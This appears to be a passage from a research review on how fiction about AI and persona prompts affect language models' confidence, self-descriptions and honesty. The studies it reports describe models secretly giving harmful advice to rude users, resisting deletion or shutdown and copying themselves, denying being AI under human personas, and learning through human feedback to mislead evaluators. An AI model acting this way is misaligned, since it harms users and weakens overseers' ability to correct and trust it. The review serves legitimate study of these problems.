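Tice and colleagues had less success with stories. They tried two collections of fiction, one of which included *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give Huck a steadfast AI companion. Both did much worse than the synthetic documents. The researchers suggest that this is because most of a novel is plot and scenery, and because their small models may have been unable to apply lessons from the stories to high-stakes decisions. The synthetic documents also had the advantage of closely resembling the test.

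The idea has still found backers. *Examples of self fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, a page on the forum LessWrong, quotes an announcement of $5,000 for Aaron Silverbook to produce about five thousand novels about AI going well. The person who announced it had helped write the AI Futures Project's sceptical essay. The funding is fairly consistent with that scepticism, because the AI Futures Project had argued that self-fulfilling misalignment, if real, would be good news, since developers could then improve a model by giving it a million stories about cooperative machines.

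### Which characters a model copies

Models can use what they know about a film character. Betley, Cocola and colleagues gave a model the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it switched to the malevolent goals of the Terminator in that film.

Human characters in fiction can also influence an assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people. In each story, one person asks another for everyday advice, such as how to plan a trip. In some, the person asking suddenly becomes insulting, and the adviser stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The researchers then had another AI system play users seeking help with topics such as medicine, finance and home safety.

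When only 100 of the 6,000 stories contained sabotage, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. Before any fine-tuning, its rate with rude users was 0.3%. In one example, the assistant gave safe advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then, after an insult, recommended bypassing it.

The assistant also picked up tastes that no character mentioned. In another set of stories, the advisers helped competently with spreadsheets while the narrator hinted at how they felt, for example by describing fingers pausing on the keys. A second model, Kimi-K2.6, then had to choose between working on a spreadsheet and giving emotional support. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after reading about advisers who seemed to like spreadsheets, 43% after neutral narration, and 16% after reading about advisers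 who seemed to dislike them. If confidence transfers the same way, a model could start to sound certain because of how a narrator describes a character, even if the character never boasts.

The researchers also compared the influence of different characters. When told not to do something, a helpful adviser in half the stories talked about bees, while a dismissive one in the other half talked about crows. After training, the assistant picked up the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The researchers repeated the experiment with the bees and crows swapped, in case bees were just easier to learn. A polite character who asked for help had somewhat less influence than one who gave it. Characters with a mug or sweatshirt from a prestigious university such as Yale or MIT had more than twice as much influence as otherwise identical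 characters from less prestigious ones.

In preliminary experiments, character traits did not pass to the assistant significantly more often from stories about AIs than from stories about people. If that holds up, HAL gets no special influence from being a computer. His manner could still give him influence, since for much of the film he is polite, expert and keen to help. The *Star Trek* computer and JARVIS are helpful as well. But so are the many human doctors, detectives and professors in fiction who always turn out to be right. They probably take up far more of the training text, and a model could learn to sound infallible from characters like Sherlock Holmes.

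These results do not fit easily with the persona selection model, which treats training examples as evidence about who the Assistant is. The assistant's examples here were stories it had written on request, and writing a story about someone who talks about bees is weak evidence about the writer. *Story Imprinting* proposes a simpler mechanism, in which the model learns how a certain kind of speaker behaves in a given situation and applies the pattern to the Assistant because the Assistant is similar enough to that speaker. The assistant described itself as an AI throughout, so it had copied a habit without taking on the character's identity.

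The stories were very short and repetitive, and the model read thousands of them in a row. When the researchers trained a base model on similar stories mixed with other text, which is closer to ordinary pretraining, the habits transferred much less. This is the AI Futures Project's point about salience, and it applies more strongly to a scattered trait such as HAL's certainty than to a quirk that appears in half of all the stories. The study measured sabotage, preferences, moral opinions and odd verbal habits, but not whether the assistant became more or less sure of itself.

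### Changing what a model says about itself

Even if a model absorbs a fictional computer's self-description, that description can cause overstatement only if it affects the model's other claims. Two papers from October 2026 tested whether training a model to describe itself in a certain way changes its other claims.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, started from a theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. The theory holds that a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes how a person reacts to events, what they notice and whether they try. The researchers fine-tuned open models on about 340 brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions in each set expressed the same belief but almost never named it. The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice factual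 questions with "I don't know" as an extra option.

The models trained on reactions from someone who feels incapable chose "I don't know" much more often than those trained on reactions from someone who feels capable. On questions that both versions answered correctly when "I don't know" wasn't an option, the "incapable" version gave it a probability of 10 to 20%, and the "capable" version 3 to 4%. Across five pairs of trained models, the incapable version's probability was 2.7 to 5.6 times the capable version's. The two versions had about the same knowledge, and the phrase "I don't know" appeared in only 4 of the 343 training reactions for the incapable belief.

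This is the best evidence so far that a model's self-model can change how much knowledge it claims, and the change took very little training. It is better evidence for understatement than for overstatement, though. A model that says "I don't know" to a question it can answer understates its knowledge. To show that the "capable" version overstates its knowledge, Wu and colleagues would have to look separately at the questions it gets wrong and compare it with the same model before training. They did neither on this task, so the gap may come entirely from the "incapable" version claiming to know less than it does.

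Stated confidence was less closely tied to beliefs about ability. On a scale from 1 to 9, the "incapable" version of one Llama model was about 2.3 points less confident than the "capable" version. But the gap was about the same between a version trained on feeling worthless and its positive counterpart. A gloomy character apparently lowers a model's stated confidence whatever the gloom is about, and a cheerful one may raise it. Developers who train an assistant to sound warm and upbeat might accidentally make it sound surer of its facts.

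The "incapable" version of the Llama model was also more likely to change its answer when a user pushed back, by between 11 and 47 percentage points depending on the training run. Two other models didn't show this effect. The Tokyo chatbot's quick apology could have a similar cause, but results this uneven are weak evidence about any particular chatbot.

The beliefs also spread when the training text presented the reactions as the thoughts of someone called Sam, which matters because fiction mostly describes characters from the outside. On a questionnaire about the self, this version had about three-quarters to four-fifths of the effect of training the model to give the reactions as its own. Wu and colleagues did not report whether training on the text about Sam also changed how often a model answered "I don't know".

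In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five open models to change what each model takes the word "I" to mean. They used 1,200 short dialogues for each of five meanings: the model's weights (the file of numbers that training produces), the process currently running, the whole family of related models, the model's goal, and its preferences. The dialogues covered what the model was and what would count as its end, but never included a claim that it wanted to survive.

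The models nevertheless became more protective of whatever they had learned to identify with. Those trained to identify with their weights rejected a plan to delete the weights 45 percentage points more often than before, and those trained to identify with the running process rejected ending it 52 points more often. The increase was only 8 points for models trained to identify with their goal. The models didn't become more resistant to change in general, and often became more willing to give up things they hadn't learned to identify with. Models that identified with something copyable also approved making a copy of themselves that served no purpose 42 to 53% of the time, compared with 15% before training.

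So a statement about what a model is can change choices it never mentions. By analogy, training a model to say that it has complete records might make it answer questions it has no information about. Hao and Ho did not test anything like this. They measured choices in imagined situations, trained each version only once, and did not look at honesty. The cases also differ in whether other training would contradict the claim. Nobody can check whether a model "is" its weights, so nothing in the rest of its training would contradict that idea. But if a model had learned to call itself incapable of error, any example of the assistant correcting a mistake would be evidence against the claim.

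## Experiments that assign a persona in the prompt

Researchers can assign a model a persona with one line in a prompt, while retraining it takes new texts and a lot of computing. The line doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model has learned the same things whether the prompt calls it an expert or a beginner. If its reported confidence differs between the two roles, the difference comes from the role. Several groups have run experiments like this, but nearly all of them assigned human roles.

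### Confidence that follows a stereotype

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on sets of ten multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, ranging from high-school to expert level. In one prompt, the researchers told the model that it was an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and had it answer the questions. In a separate prompt, they described a person, A, with the same role and asked how many of the ten questions A would get right. All three models predicted high scores for experts and low scores for laymen, but their own accuracy stayed about the same whichever role they answered in.

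The researchers show these results in charts, using a measure from psychology called overplacement. It compares how far a forecast for someone else overshoots with how far a forecast for oneself does:

$$\text{overplacement} = (C_{\text{role}} - A_{\text{role}}) - (C_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{self}})$$

Here *C* is the forecast score and *A* is the actual score. Suppose a model forecasts that an expert will get nine out of ten questions right, but gets six right when it answers as an expert. That forecast is three too high. With no role, it forecasts seven for itself and gets six, so that forecast is one too high. The model therefore overplaces the expert by 3 − 1 = 2 questions. If it forecasts three for a layman and again gets six right in that role, the score is −3 − 1 = −4, so it underplaces the layman by four questions. All three models tested overplaced experts and underplaced laymen.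 Llama and GPT-4o also underplaced the randomly chosen person, while Claude's forecasts for that role were more accurate.

The wording of the forecasting prompt weakens this evidence. Experts do beat laypeople at physics questions, so a model that predicts a higher score for an expert called A is making a sensible prediction about A, not about itself. The measure counts this as an error only because calling the model an expert doesn't make it better at physics.

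A second experiment in the same paper avoids this problem because both prompts addressed the model as "you". They assigned it a race, a gender and an age group. Llama and Claude then predicted fewer right answers than they went on to get, whatever the persona, and they predicted fewer as women than as men. GPT-4o's predictions were closer to its real scores and hardly varied. The paper is inconsistent about Asian personas, describing them as more confident than others in one place and as underconfident in another. Accuracy again changed very little. The roles therefore led two of the models to predict lower scores, possibly because they expected ordinary people to struggle with physics.

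All three models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the persona test on newer ones.

Experiments of this kind can show that a role changes a model's confidence without changing its knowledge, but not which role the model plays when nobody assigns one. If a model sounds surer when a prompt calls it an expert, it can imitate experts, but its default way of speaking may not come from them. The "no persona" condition is also not a neutral baseline if, as Shanahan and colleagues argue, a chatbot has no true voice underneath its roles. Removing the persona prompt would then return the model to the Assistant role, and the experiment would be comparing one character with another.

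### Anxious and careless judges

In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a personality instead of an occupation. The models graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and stated their confidence in the grade, from 0 to 100. Human assessors had already graded the same passages. The five models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3, and DeepSeek-V3. Each did the task with no personality and then with a high or low level of each of the Big Five personality traits, which include neuroticism (a tendency to worry) and conscientiousness (being organised and reliable).

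High neuroticism made every model except DeepSeek-V3 less confident in its wrong grades. The prompt told the model to "mention your fears or doubts" and to make self-critical remarks, so the models that lowered their confidence may only have been following instructions.

The prompt for low conscientiousness described a relaxed person who dislikes schedules and leaves things until the last minute. It didn't mention doubt, but it still reduced overconfidence in all 24 combinations of model, passage collection and prompt style. The models seem to have added a trait that the prompt left out. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model in this role is less compelled to defend the authority of its own judgements.

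Llama-3-70B was the only model in which the high-extraversion prompt, which described someone who speaks with "enthusiasm and confidence", was clearly worse than no personality at limiting overconfidence. A bold tone evidently doesn't always come with high stated confidence. For most of *2001*, HAL probably has more in common with the highly conscientious character, who is meticulous and never fails to follow through. The prompt for that character made several models most confident in their correct grades, but it was poor at lowering their confidence in incorrect ones.

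None of this means that the careless or anxious judges knew better when they were wrong. Chen and colleagues combined two scores. The first, *R_O*, is 1 minus the average confidence in wrong answers. The second, *R_U*, is the average confidence in right answers. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{HMR} = \frac{2R_O R_U}{R_O + R_U}$$

A model that always reports 90% confidence gets 0.1 and 0.9, for an overall score of 0.18, while one that always reports 50% gets 0.5 on both and 0.5 overall. Neither model's confidence helps tell right answers from wrong ones, so lowering every confidence rating can look like better judgement. This probably explains some of the improvement, because the neurotic and careless personas also became less confident in their correct grades.

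The stated confidence carried some information about the human grades. The researchers trained a classifier to predict those grades from the outputs of all eleven versions of a model, and it did worse without the confidence numbers.

The personalities also affected the grades, which suggests that a role can change a model's ability. In every model, a blunt, sceptical character with low agreeableness agreed with the human assessors better than the default did. With DeepSeek-V3 on one collection, agreement rose from 0.275 to 0.308 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues think that training on human preferences makes models grade too generously, and that a disagreeable role corrects for this.

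### Whether an expert role makes answers more accurate

One of the odder findings about prompts and accuracy involves *Star Trek*. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) tested Meta's Llama2-70B and two smaller models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They first tried sixty handwritten combinations of phrases such as "You are an expert mathematician" and "This will be fun!" They then used an optimiser, a program that has the model propose prompts for itself and keeps the one that scores best on practice questions.

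With 50 practice questions, the winning prompt for Llama2-70B asked "Command" to "plot a course through this turbulence and locate the source of the anomaly". The answer had to begin as a captain's log with a stardate. The table compares this prompt with the best handwritten prompt and with no system prompt. The model reasoned step by step in all three cases.

| System prompt | The optimiser's 50 questions | 50 other questions | Average |
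|---|---|---|---|
| *Star Trek* | 66% | 52% | 59% |
| Best handwritten prompt | 44% | 68% | 56% |
| None | not given | 60% | not given |

The gain over the best handwritten prompt was three points on average, and even that is doubtful, because each prompt did better on the questions that the researchers had used to pick it. On the 50 questions held back from the optimiser, the *Star Trek* prompt did worse than all sixty handwritten versions, including the blank one. Each question is worth two points on a test this short, so chance could explain much of this. When the optimiser had 100 practice questions instead, it produced a different story, in which the life of a president's adviser depends on the answer.

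The result has no bearing on honesty, though it can look like evidence that models respond to science fiction. Battle and Gollapudi checked only whether the final number was right and didn't ask the model how sure it was or what it could do. The captain's log in the prompt also put the model in the role of the captain rather than the ship's computer.

Later tests of ordinary expert personas have mostly found no gain in factual accuracy. A 2025 report from Wharton's Generative AI Labs concluded that these personas don't improve it, and Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that they can reduce it. On MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model correctly gave the chance of rolling at least 3 with two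 dice as 35 in 36. When given a maths expert persona, it miscounted the ways to roll less than 3 and got the answer wrong.

Expert personas improved writing, role-play and the extraction of information from text, which are tasks that depend on style or following instructions. A "safety monitor" persona also raised a model's refusal rate for harmful requests on one test from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts from pretraining. By contrast, models trained to reason at length improved at reasoning, coding and science with any persona, whether or not its expertise was relevant, so the extra text may have mattered more than the role.

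If an expert role lowers accuracy while confidence stays the same, the model becomes more overconfident without sounding any different. Hu and colleagues measured accuracy, quality and safety, so their results don't show whether confidence also fell.

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined longer answers, which leave more room for invention than multiple-choice tests do. It used requests in which real users had assigned a chatbot a role. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered each request with and without the role. Another model scored the answers against a checklist, and three people checked a sample of the scoring.

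Most of the models showed more expert knowledge in their answers when the prompt assigned them a role. The gain was nearly 20 points out of 100 for the Qwen models and 7.7 for GPT-5.4, while Claude hardly changed. Scores for following exact instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, fell by 17 to 30 points across all eight models.

The score most relevant to overstatement measures unsupported details, such as statistics, studies and web addresses with no basis in the conversation. Giving a statistic implies having a source for it, so inventing one is a kind of false claim to information. The roles made little difference to this score. Changes ranged from 2.45 points worse to 0.91 points better, and the overall decline disappeared once Ji and colleagues adjusted for answer length. Models wrote longer answers when given an expert persona, and so had more chances to include unsupported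 details. The researchers checked only whether anything supported the details, not whether they were false.

The researchers read through 321 failures by the largest Qwen model in its assigned roles, which came from about 7% of its responses. A third were unsupported statistics, and a quarter were names of people, organisations or the like. Such fake precision makes an answer look well researched even if it includes no statement of confidence.

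*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports that expert roles encourage more cautious language and more context, but make answers somewhat less clear and direct. This need not conflict with the high scores that Xu and colleagues' models forecast for experts, since real experts also qualify what they write and still do well in exams. A model that copied them faithfully would hedge its sentences and still report high confidence, so researchers who measured only its wording or only its reported confidence could easily get the wrong impression.

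### Personas that hide the AI

Some roles change whether a model admits to being an AI, which is a more basic part of its self-presentation. For *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Britain's AI Security Institute, asked six models questions such as "Are you a human?" under different system prompts. They counted a reply as disclosure only if it clearly identified the speaker as an AI, so evasive replies counted as failures.

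Most of the models almost always disclosed that they were AIs when they were acting as helpful assistants. When the system prompt gave them a simple human role, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most of them. One model replied, "No, I'm Marcus—just a regular guy." Telling the models to stay in character lowered the rate further, and telling them never to admit to being an AI brought it below 1.5% for every model. When the prompt combined that last instruction with a rule to always disclose when asked, the rate still stayed below 25%.

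The prompt did not tell the models to deny being an AI when they played Jane, a 20-year-old woman. They inferred from the persona that she would say she is human. A fictional computer's name might similarly imply claims that the prompt doesn't state.

In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) questioned sixteen openly available models less directly, asking how they had acquired their knowledge and then asking three more questions about their reasoning and its limits. A reply counted as disclosure if it mentioned being an AI, described the model's training or denied having human experience.

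| Role in the system prompt | Replies that disclosed being an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

With the neurosurgeon persona, only 3.8% of first answers about where the knowledge came from disclosed that the speaker was an AI. In one conversation, the model described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years. This greatly overstated its experience, although the prompt had encouraged the claim by describing a renowned surgeon with 25 years of practice. Some of the replies that didn't disclose may also have just left the subject out rather than inventing a career.

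The model's answers as a surgeon also mentioned uncertainty and the limits of its knowledge. Someone checking only for overconfidence might have been reassured by their modesty and missed that the model had never operated on anyone. Hedged wording is therefore poor evidence that a model is describing itself accurately.

Diep also tested instructions meant to restore honesty without removing the persona. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised the neurosurgeon's disclosure rate only from 22.7% to 26.2%, while the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. Telling the model that it was role-playing lowered the rate to 12.4%. The effect of the targeted sentence varied widely between models, raising one model's rate by 89.5 points and lowering another's by 8. Larger models did not reliably disclose more often than smaller ones.

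Most of these models could therefore describe themselves correctly, but didn't because of the role. That makes the false biography a different kind of error from a chatbot inventing the time in Tokyo because it fails to account for having no clock. Whether the biography is dishonest depends on the audience, since a user who asked for a pretend surgeon knows it is false and a patient who meets one on a clinic's website doesn't.

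A model playing HAL would easily pass both disclosure tests because HAL is open about being a computer, but the model could still boast of a perfect record.

### Prompts that name a fictional computer

No published experiment appears to have told a model to play HAL, JARVIS, an oracle or an all-knowing AI and then measured its confidence or counted its false claims about itself. None of the main studies of personas includes such a test, though a paper about something else could have a small one in its appendix. xAI's early prompts for Grok named fictional machines, but not as part of a published experiment.

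The nearest work is about fictional characters in general. For *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024) collected 72,000 interviews with more than 2,000 characters, including 18,000 questions meant to provoke errors. They wanted to stop characters from showing knowledge they shouldn't have. A model playing a Victorian character, for example, might discuss smartphones because it learned about them in training. Their method limits how much the answers draw on what the model learned in training, and it reduced errors about time by 44% in interviews where the date mattered.

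Sadeq and colleagues compared what a character said with what that character should know. Overstatement depends instead on what the *model* knows or can do, so the same response can meet one standard and fail the other. If a model playing HAL insisted that it had a perfect record and was reading the ship's sensors, it would be faithful to the character but would be claiming a reliability and a source of data that it doesn't have.

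A direct test would be easy to run, but the prompt would need careful wording. Calling the model "incapable of error" would mainly test whether it follows instructions, the same problem as with the neurotic judge that was told to express doubt. A prompt that gave only the name HAL 9000 would leave the model to supply the character's traits from its training data. The model might then sound certain, or it might deliberately repeat HAL's mistake about the antenna. A second version that named Multivac would help separate the effect of playing a computer from the effect of playing a confident computer, since Multivac is best known for saying that it doesn't have enough data.

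## Tests of how well models judge their own answers and abilities

Even without an assigned role, chatbots are usually too sure of their answers and too optimistic about what they can do. Much of the excess certainty about answers appears in post-training, where scoring rules and human ratings could produce it even if fiction had no influence. The claim that fictional computers shape models fits better with how models describe their own behaviour, because they mostly describe AI assistants in general, in flattering terms.

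### The same answer from two speakers

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families before and after instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The researchers measured confidence by the probability each model gave to the letters A to D, rather than by asking the models to state it.

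The base models' calibration error averaged about 6 points. Instruction tuning made the models slightly more accurate but raised the error to about 19 points, and the chat template raised it to 22. The base models had already been trained on whatever their training text contained about infallible computers, yet by this measure they were not badly overconfident. Fiction could still contribute to overconfidence if post-training then selects an overconfident character, as the persona selection model allows.

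Base models did much worse when they had to state their confidence. The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked the model for its confidence as a percentage. The error averaged 39 points for base models and 61 for tuned models with the chat template. These larger errors leave more room for the models to be influenced by how speakers in the training text, fictional or not, express confidence.

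To test whether it matters who gives an answer, the researchers put the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model gave to the word "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a percentage, and a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how much higher confidence was when the answer appeared as the assistant's own.

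| Measure of confidence | Average of the six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Seven-step scale | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The paper's headline figure of up to 26% higher confidence corresponds to the average on the seven-step scale, but models varied widely. On that scale, the gap was 46 points for the larger Qwen model and under 3 for the larger Llama. The effect also appeared on maths problems, questions about common misconceptions and questions without listed options.

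The remedy is to show the model its own answer as if the user had written it, and then ask how likely the answer is to be right. This needs no retraining and cut the average calibration error by 10 to 26 points, depending on the measure.

Part of that gain probably comes from simply lowering confidence in every option. Only one of the four options was right, so a model's confidence in all four should add up to 100%. It added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers were the assistant's, so lowering every figure would bring the total closer to 100%. The totals were still between 135% and 243% when the answers were the user's. The extra confidence was also nearly the same for right and wrong answers, so the remedy seems to reduce excess confidence more than it helps a model spot its mistakes.

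Models that trust an answer more when it is presented as their own than as a human's resemble HAL, who blames human error for its own wrong prediction. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues have a simpler explanation. They think the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident, since otherwise it would have given a different one. The percentage prompts also asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, which may have added to the gap. A further test could attribute the answer to a different AI system. If models also trusted that answer more than a user's, they would be favouring machines in general, which would better fit an explanation based on fiction.

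### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes confident errors to how developers train and grade models. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts with pretraining. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but people's birthdays follow no pattern, so it can only know the ones it has seen in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the paper's analysis implies that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

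Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but most tests of language models give no credit for that. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs *k* points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its average score for answering is:

$$\text{expected score} = p - (1-p)\,k$$

If a model has a 20% chance of being right and there is no penalty for errors, a guess earns 0.2 points on average, which is more than the 0 points for not answering. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess earns an average of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, so the model should admit that it doesn't know.

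Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold *t* in their instructions and set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*), which makes answering worthwhile only above that threshold. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula.)

When a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing scores better on average than saying "I don't know". Even a random guess at the time in Tokyo, to the minute, has a 1 in 1,440 chance of being right. The researchers examined ten popular tests, nine of which graded answers only as right or wrong. The instructions for the tenth suggest that an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

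This calculation shows which strategy scores best, but not that models have learned it. OpenAI's public summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations". Evaluations would instead influence models through developers who tune them to score well. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), again attributes hallucinations to both pretraining and tests that reward only accuracy. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of invented references, points out that the original analysis doesn't separate a model's lack of knowledge from its incentive to guess.

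Training experiments give the account some support. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" when uncertain significantly reduced models' wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) discusses a model that was rewarded only for correct numerical answers to school maths problems and then invented tool use on other tasks. Because that training never rewarded declining to answer, the model had no chance to learn when to do it.

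If the prompt states that an error costs 3 points, a good test-taker should decline to answer whenever its confidence is below 75%, while an all-knowing computer character, certain of every answer, should keep answering. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models would adjust as the test-taker should.

### What raters reward

Human ratings also shape post-training. Developers show people pairs of replies, train a "reward model" to predict which reply people would prefer, and train the chatbot to score well with that model. DeVilling argues that raters prefer confident fluency to admissions of uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found a narrower bias in four collections of rated replies. Raters disliked hedging but didn't favour emphatic certainty.

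Hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. These differences are small, but a reward model trained on such data scored plain wording much higher than either. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain wording an average score of 4.03, emphatic wording 0.82 and hedged wording −1.86.

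These raters would therefore mark down HAL's boast of being "incapable of error" but favor its flat, unhedged manner. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found a similar mixture in models' wrong answers, about 75% of which had no hedge but only 2.1% of which were assertive. The hedges carried some information, since hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%.

A plain answer can overstate a model's certainty because people take it as certain. Zhou and colleagues had 25 people play a trivia game in which an AI called Marvin began an answer and the player decided whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up. Players relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time after plain openings such as "The answer is", about as often as after emphatic ones. After hedged openings, they did so only about 10% of the time.

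In another version, Marvin was confidently wrong five times in the first twenty rounds and well calibrated afterwards. Players made the right choice in only 86% of the later rounds, compared with 98% for another group whose Marvin began by hedging correct answers. Early overconfidence seems to have harmed players' later choices more than early underconfidence did.

When prompted to express their certainty, the base models in the study used more hedges than emphatic phrases, and models trained on human ratings did the reverse. These models date from 2023 or earlier, but other experiments had similar results. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), researchers attached different confidence scores to the same reply. Reward models preferred the version with the higher score, whether or not people had preferred the reply. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that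 training on human feedback raised evaluators' approval by 6% to 14% but barely made the answers more correct. The evaluators also accepted more wrong answers than before.

Rewards for guessing and lower ratings for hedged answers could make a model overconfident even if its training text contained no stories about talking computers. Fiction might still contribute indirectly if raters give hedged answers lower scores because they expect a computer to know the answer. Researchers could test this by telling some raters that a person wrote the reply.

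### Self-descriptions that fit any AI assistant

A model's claims about its abilities and behaviour are different from its confidence in an answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested such claims as predictions. They measured how twelve models, some of them the same model with and without extra reasoning, behaved in nine evaluations covering knowledge, discrimination, lying under pressure, blackmail and other behaviour. They then asked each model how often it would behave in a given way in each situation.

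In the test of whether models give in to pressure, for example, a model answered exam questions and a user then insisted that a different option was right. The researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each school or university subject. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would give in, it predicted 0% in every subject. It also predicted 0% for "a capable AI assistant".

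The table shows how well different kinds of prediction matched a model's measured behaviour. A correlation of 1 means predictions and behaviour rose and fell exactly together, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Information given | Subject of the question | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | AI agents in general | +0.16 |
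| Exact test questions | The model itself | +0.24 |
| Exact test questions | AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Exact test questions | Other models, each asked about itself | +0.35 |
| None: the other models' measured behaviour | Not applicable | +0.53 |

Direct self-reports barely predicted the model's behaviour. Showing the model the exact questions helped, but asking about AI agents in general worked about as well, and the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could be due to chance. Other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better than its own predictions did.

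The models largely agreed on which exam subjects were hard, so each model had little distinctive to report about itself there. But they differed a great deal in whether they broke company policy when working as an airline's customer service agent, and they still couldn't predict their own behaviour well.

On four of the evaluations, the correlation for frontier models' direct self-reports was only 0.02 higher than for smaller models', though the true gain could be somewhat larger. Giving a model a record of its own past behaviour raised the correlation to +0.19, but a different model given the same record reached +0.28.

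*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), a philosophy paper, offers a way to understand such failures by distinguishing the information a model contains from the information its self-assessments can use. A model may have internal signs that it is about to make a mistake, and even act on them, without those signs affecting what it says about itself. The paper cites an experiment in which a researcher planted known concepts in models' internal activity and asked the models about them. Under the most favourable conditions, the best models detected the planted concept in only about 20% of trials.

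Models gave more favorable estimates when the question named them than when it asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate would be harmful, models' estimates from a description were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the knowledge test, where a high score is good, naming the model raised the estimate.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the general picture comes from text about AI assistants. This is close to what the claim about fictional computers requires, since a model that describes itself from a stock picture of AI could have taken parts of it from HAL or the *Star Trek* computer. The raised estimate on the knowledge test is also in the expected direction. But text about assistants includes news, product pages and chat transcripts as well as fiction, and the researchers did not trace the picture to any of these sources.

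Fiction explains less well why the models underestimated their own harmful behaviour. HAL and the Terminator would give a model little reason to think that AIs are harmless, and the models rated themselves as better behaved than AI in general. Post-training is a likelier source, because it repeatedly shows the Assistant behaving well. A model could learn from those examples that the Assistant is good without learning how often it gives in to pressure.

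Comparing the models that Tice and colleagues trained with and without text about AI would be a more direct test. If the stock picture comes from that text, a model trained without it should predict its own behaviour differently, but that difference alone wouldn't show whether stories or the other filtered text caused it.

### Noticing missing tools and information

A model's claim to have access to a tool is easier to check than a claim about its character. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 1,749 requests involving 906 real online tools, such as weather services. In a third of the requests, the model had everything it needed. In another third, the researchers removed a necessary tool from the model's list. In the rest, they removed information from the request, for example by changing "What is the weather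 in Pittsburgh?" to "What is the weather?"

The model then had to answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether it had the right tools or enough information. When a tool or information was missing, both "no" and "I don't know" counted as noticing. The models all date from 2024.

| Model | Said "yes" when it had everything | Noticed a missing tool | Noticed missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
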